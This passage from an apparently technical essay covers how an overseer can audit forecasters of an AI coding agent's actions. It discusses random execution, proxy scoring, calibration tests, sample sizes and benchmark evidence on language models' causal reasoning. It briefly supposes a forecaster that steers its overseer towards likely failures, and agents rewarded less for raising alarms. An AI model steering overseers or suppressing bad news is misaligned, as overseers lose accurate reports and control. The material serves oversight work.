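3. If random execution is too dangerous, can the overseer put a number on how good the result is? It can then pay a forecaster for a recommendation and follow it.
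4. If it can't, does it have two forecasters with the same information and no common interest in the decision? It can then pay each for being more accurate than the other.
5. Will anyone observe the outcome in time to pay for it? If not, the overseer needs a trusted proxy, such as the replay of recorded traffic. Without either, no payment can reward accuracy, and the overseer should not train an agent on the forecasts.

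Rewarding a forecaster for recommendations or for relative accuracy can make it honest but doesn't supply missing information, such as an engineer's private reasons for a veto. An overseer might instead decide that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. Dynomight considers this legitimate but warns that if the overseer is wrong, the results will be meaningless and nothing will reveal the error.

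The proxy can be something the overseer already knows. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose that the overseer withhold a noisy private signal about one of the actions, such as an engineer's verdict on a patch. The forecasters predict this signal, and the overseer scores their predictions against it whichever action it chooses.

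In the simulations, the signal was right two-thirds of the time. If an action succeeds with probability p, the chance of a favourable signal is then 1/3 + p/3, so a forecast of 60 percent for the signal corresponds to an 80 percent chance of success. An error of one point in the forecast becomes an error of three points in p, so a weak signal needs very accurate forecasters. An overseer with no signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the proceeds. The overseer can also ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Rewarding agreement works even if nobody sees the outcome. With either method, the people who supply the signal must not collude with the forecasters.

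| Remedy | What it requires | What it guarantees | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the forecaster everything | A complete record that the forecaster can interpret | Conditional and causal forecasts agree | Actions missing from the logs; a forecaster that gains by steering |
| Following the forecasts, asked for just before the decision | Forecasters who have shared all their information by then | The winning action's final forecast is causal | Earlier forecasts; rejected actions |
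| Random execution with weighted scores | A known chance for every action, and an overseer who honours the draw | Honest causal forecasts for every action | Actions too dangerous for the lottery; forecasters with an outside stake |
| Settling bets only on random draws | Some decisions by lottery, with very large stakes | Causal forecasts from traders who care only about their bets | Prices that someone distorts to win the decision |
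| Paying for a recommendation | A numerical value for the result, and a promise to follow the advice | The action the forecaster thinks best, with an honest average | Rejected actions; the record of results |
| Scoring two forecasters against each other | Shared beliefs and no collusion | In equilibrium, the best action and an accurate forecast for it | Errors that both make; many rejected actions |
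| Scoring on a proxy | A signal that neither the decision nor the forecasters can influence | Honest forecasts of the proxy | Any difference between the proxy and the outcome |

If the forecasters are human traders, *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) offers a simpler way to run weighted scores. Traders pay the ordinary price in advance, which is the most they can lose, and never get a refund. A contract bought for 30 cents on an action with a 5 percent chance of execution pays $20 if the overseer executes the action and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise.

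### Ranking code changes

Suppose the coding agent proposes 2,000 small changes a month, and engineers can undo a bad one within minutes. The forecast is whether the company will have to roll a change back within a week. The overseer can record everything the agent saw, but engineers also turn down changes on hunches they never write down, so the record is incomplete.

Random execution does little harm here, so the design uses it. Engineers judge every change, and software then randomly selects 2 percent of all proposals to merge regardless of the verdict. Changes that touch payment records are excluded from the random selection.

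If the engineers approve half the proposals, the company merges 1,000 approved changes a month and about 20 that the engineers rejected. Each rejected change had a 1 in 50 chance of being merged, so each one that was merged counts 50 times in the weighted logs, and the 20 together represent all 1,000 rejected changes. If 12 percent of approved changes and 28 percent of rejected ones need rolling back, the weighted logs give an average of 20 percent, which is the causal forecast for a change merged regardless of the engineers' judgment. After five months, this estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the lottery has caused about 28 rollbacks in addition to the 600 that approved changes would have caused anyway.

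An overseer who keeps training the forecaster while the agent learns should use the same weights in the forecaster's score. This doesn't require a second forecaster.

### Deleting data and contacting outsiders

Logs are much less helpful for actions that an overseer rarely approves. Suppose it approves 5 percent of the deletions an agent proposes, and 1 percent of those destroy data that somebody needed. If it had approved every proposal, between 0.05 and 95.05 percent would have destroyed needed data, depending on how many of the rejected deletions were harmful. An overseer can't responsibly narrow this range by approving deletions at random. Random trials would also be a slow way to learn, because an action with a 1 percent chance of disaster has about a 5 percent chance of causing none in 300 trials.

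Replacing the action with a reversible one is better. The agent could cut off access to the data for 60 days before deleting it, and the forecaster could predict whether anyone will ask for it back in that time. The overseer can have access cut off this way for every proposal, or for a random share, and score the forecasts. Counting requests over 60 days misses data that people need only once a year, such as tax records, so the overseer should keep a backup or exclude that data.

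There is no comparable trial for an email to a customer or a regulator. But the overseer can have someone read every draft before anyone decides whether to send it, and score the forecaster on the reader's verdict, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's proposal. The reader may misjudge how an outsider would react, so the forecast should be able to block a message but not approve one. A person should also have to approve each message before it is sent.

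Rewarding the forecaster for a recommendation is possible for these actions if "do nothing" is among the options and the overseer can value the results. But the reward comes only after the overseer has acted, so a bad recommendation may do permanent damage before it lowers the forecaster's reward.

### Why calibration proves nothing

Checking a forecaster's calibration, as most people would, can't show whether there is a selection effect. A forecaster is calibrated if events assigned a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time. Suppose the forecasts for executed actions average 80 percent, and 80 percent of those actions succeed. The forecaster could pass this test with a large selection effect or none.

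For example, a forecaster might rate 1,000 proposals at 0.80. Half are strong and succeed 90 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 40 percent of the time. The forecaster can't tell them apart, but the overseer, based on a private review, approves 80 percent of the strong ones and 20 percent of the weak ones.

| | Strong | Weak | Success rate if executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 80% |
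| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 50% |
| All proposals | 500 | 500 | 65% |

The forecast is right for approved proposals and 15 points too high for proposals in general. To find this out, the overseer draws 200 of the proposals at random and executes them regardless of the review. If 130 succeed, the success rate is 65 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.034

The gap of 0.15 is more than four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

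The overseer must draw the sample from all the proposals, because drawing only from those it had rejected would give a success rate of 50 percent and exaggerate the error. The forecaster must also give its forecast before anyone knows whether the action is in the sample, because otherwise it could give different forecasts for sampled actions.

The verdicts can help explain the gap. If the forecaster gave 0.80 both to sampled proposals that passed the review and to those that failed it, but the first group succeeds 80 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, then the review contains information that the forecaster lacks. Showing the forecaster the verdicts would correct the forecasts.

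Ordinary calibration is still worth checking first. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if a model's probabilities for what people observe are wrong, its answers about interventions are not guaranteed to be correct, even if it has the causal relationships right.

### How large the sample should be

The overseer should first decide how small a gap it needs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If p is the suspected success rate and δ is the gap between it and the forecast, the required number of random executions is about

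n = 8 × p(1 − p) / δ²

For a forecast of 0.80, this gives:

| Real success rate | Gap | Random executions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points | 80 |
| 70% | 10 points | 170 |
| 75% | 5 points | 600 |
| 78% | 2 points | 3,400 |

In the code example, detecting the difference between a forecast of 12 percent and a real rollback rate of 20 percent takes about 200 random merges, which the 2 percent lottery provides in five months. Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many merges. An overseer with fewer decisions has to wait longer, raise the lottery rate, or settle for detecting only large gaps.

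The formula assumes independent results. If one faulty server causes 30 rollbacks in a week, those 30 changes provide little more information than one. The overseer should also choose the sample size in advance, since checking every day and stopping at the first alarming gap produces false alarms. The overseer can test forecasts with different values together by averaging the difference between each outcome and its forecast.

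Each kind of action needs its own sample. In the fault-alarm example, the outage forecast was 16.4 points too high after an alarm and 7.0 points too low after silence. A sample with equal numbers of each would show an average error of 4.7 points and hide that the ranking was backwards.

### Paired questions

An overseer can test a model forecaster without executing anything by giving it the same record twice and changing one sentence. In one version, the agent chose to raise the alarm. In the other, a coin assigned the alarm regardless of what the agent had seen. If the record doesn't show whether the service has a fault, and the forecaster knows how the agent behaves, the right answers in the fault-alarm example are:

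| Question | The agent chose it | A coin assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be an outage after an alarm? | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| Will there be an outage after silence? | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Was there a fault before the alarm? | 66.7% | 10% |
| Was there a fault before the silence? | 1.2% | 10% |

A difference between the outage answers suggests that the forecaster treats the agent's choice as evidence. The answer to the coin version may still be wrong, since a model might lower its forecast from 20 to 15 percent when it should go to 3.9. If there is no difference, the forecaster may have overlooked the sentence that distinguishes the two versions, or the record may already show the fault, in which case 30 percent is the right answer to both versions for a faulty service with an alarm. The overseer can tell these explanations apart by trying the questions on simulated services with known answers.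 The overseer should also repeat each question and include pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week, to see how much the answers vary for no reason.

The questions about the fault are useful because a coin toss can't change what was already true. If the answer to the coin version depends on whether the coin assigned an alarm or silence, the forecaster is still drawing inferences from the action. Epidemiologists call such questions negative controls. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used them on people simulated by language models. In one experiment, each simulated person talked to a chatbot that either praised or criticised a film. The researchers then asked about race, citizenship and other traits that the conversation couldn't alter.

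The reported traits often differed between the two conditions, so the models were in effect simulating different people. The size of the difference varied greatly, and two of the smaller models showed almost none in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues caution that small samples produce some difference by chance, and that a trait unrelated to the outcome can stay the same even when the estimated effect is badly biased.

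Gui and Toubia (2023) provide the closest evidence on the paired questions in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, as a simulated shopper, whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices. When they raised a product's price, the prices of rival products and the price the shopper had last paid also rose in the simulation. The model's demand curve rose before it fell, while the curve from a survey of 991 people sloped downwards. Gui and Toubia blame the ambiguity of the question, which could mean that someone set the price or that it merely happened to be at that level.

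In a 2025 revision of the paper, the prompt stated that the price had been drawn at random. Prediction error fell by between 1 percent and over 60 percent across a series of GPT models. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. The new prompt also cast the model as an expert on customers instead of a customer, so the mention of randomness may not explain all of the improvement.

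When they trained GPT-4o-mini on the survey together with irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, its error was 0.233 if the prompts never mentioned the random prices and 0.120 if the prompts mentioned them in both training and testing. In the code lottery, an overseer who trains a forecaster on both chosen and random merges should therefore label the random ones.

Putting more information in the prompt had mixed results. As Gui and Toubia expanded the description of each simulated shopper from 14 traits to 30, the error first fell and then rose. When they specified a rival's price, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Lin and colleagues found that general demographic details sometimes made the problem worse, while details related to the question usually reduced it. Giving a model forecaster a complete record is therefore less safe in practice than in theory,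 and the overseer should check that each addition improves the forecasts.

### Evidence on language models

Current models can answer causal questions well if they can run experiments and are told what to compare. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) put models in simulated worlds where they could observe a system or change it. On yes-or-no questions that specified the comparison, nine of 17 models scored at least 96 percent in one or more set-ups.

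The scores were much lower when models had to decide what to investigate. In the harder test, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre was failing, and the model had 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. To pass, it had to recover at least 90 percent of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. The rates at which they found a working remedy, with or without the right explanation, were higher:

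| What made the records misleading | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common cause made a harmless factor look responsible | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| A filter determined which cases appeared | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| A common cause reversed the apparent direction of an effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A treatment helped one group and harmed another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The GPT figures rest on six worlds of each kind, with three runs per world, so small differences mean little. A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It found a remedy in 51 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for Astra. The script succeeded because it tested the controls, which a forecaster working from fixed logs can't do.

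Other benchmarks supply the evidence and test the model's answer. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took 1,500 yes-or-no questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and replaced names such as "smoking" with placeholders. Five small models' accuracy on interventions fell from 61.8 to 54.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while their accuracy on observations stayed at about 51 percent. Nine larger open-weight models lost an average of 6.7 points on interventions. This suggests that the models relied partly on what they already knew about the things named in the questions. But the main test scored only the first word of each answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning first, and they were not the strongest models available.

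*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on data containing traps such as confounding and selection bias. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43 percent of the available points when it could write code. Without code, it scored 61 percent when the question named the trap but only 18 percent when there were no hints. In a separate example, GPT-4o judged a drink healthy when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Newer models would probably do better, but an overseer can easily test for this by renaming the actions and seeing whether the forecasts change.

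Training on experimental data may not be enough to teach a forecaster the difference between causal effects and correlations. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) used artificial worlds in which one variable raised another although the two were negatively correlated. At six increasing shares of experimental training data, from none to all, the model's accuracy on the direction of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a forecaster has learned causal effects because its training data included random executions.

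### Signs of trouble

Between audits, the overseer can check its existing records for warning signs. One sign is that actions that disclose bad news earn low rewards, as the alarms did. To check for this, the overseer can compare the average reward for raising an alarm, admitting a mistake or asking for help with the average for carrying on as usual. A lower reward doesn't prove there is a selection effect, because some alarms are false. The lower reward is more worrying if alarms become rarer while customers keep reporting as many faults as before.

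Forecasts for rejected actions can also drift, because nobody tests them. To detect this, the overseer can set aside 100 old proposals and ask the current forecaster about them every month. If the average forecast probability of an outage rises from 20 to 30 percent for the rejected proposals, while the service and the evidence about those proposals stay the same, the forecaster's training has probably caused the rise.

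The overseer should also compare the forecaster's accuracy with the results of the chosen actions. A falling Brier loss may mean that the forecasts are improving, or that the overseer is choosing actions that are easier to predict, as when the forecaster steered the overseer towards a likely failure. If the loss falls but the success rate doesn't rise, the overseer should do the next audit earlier than planned.
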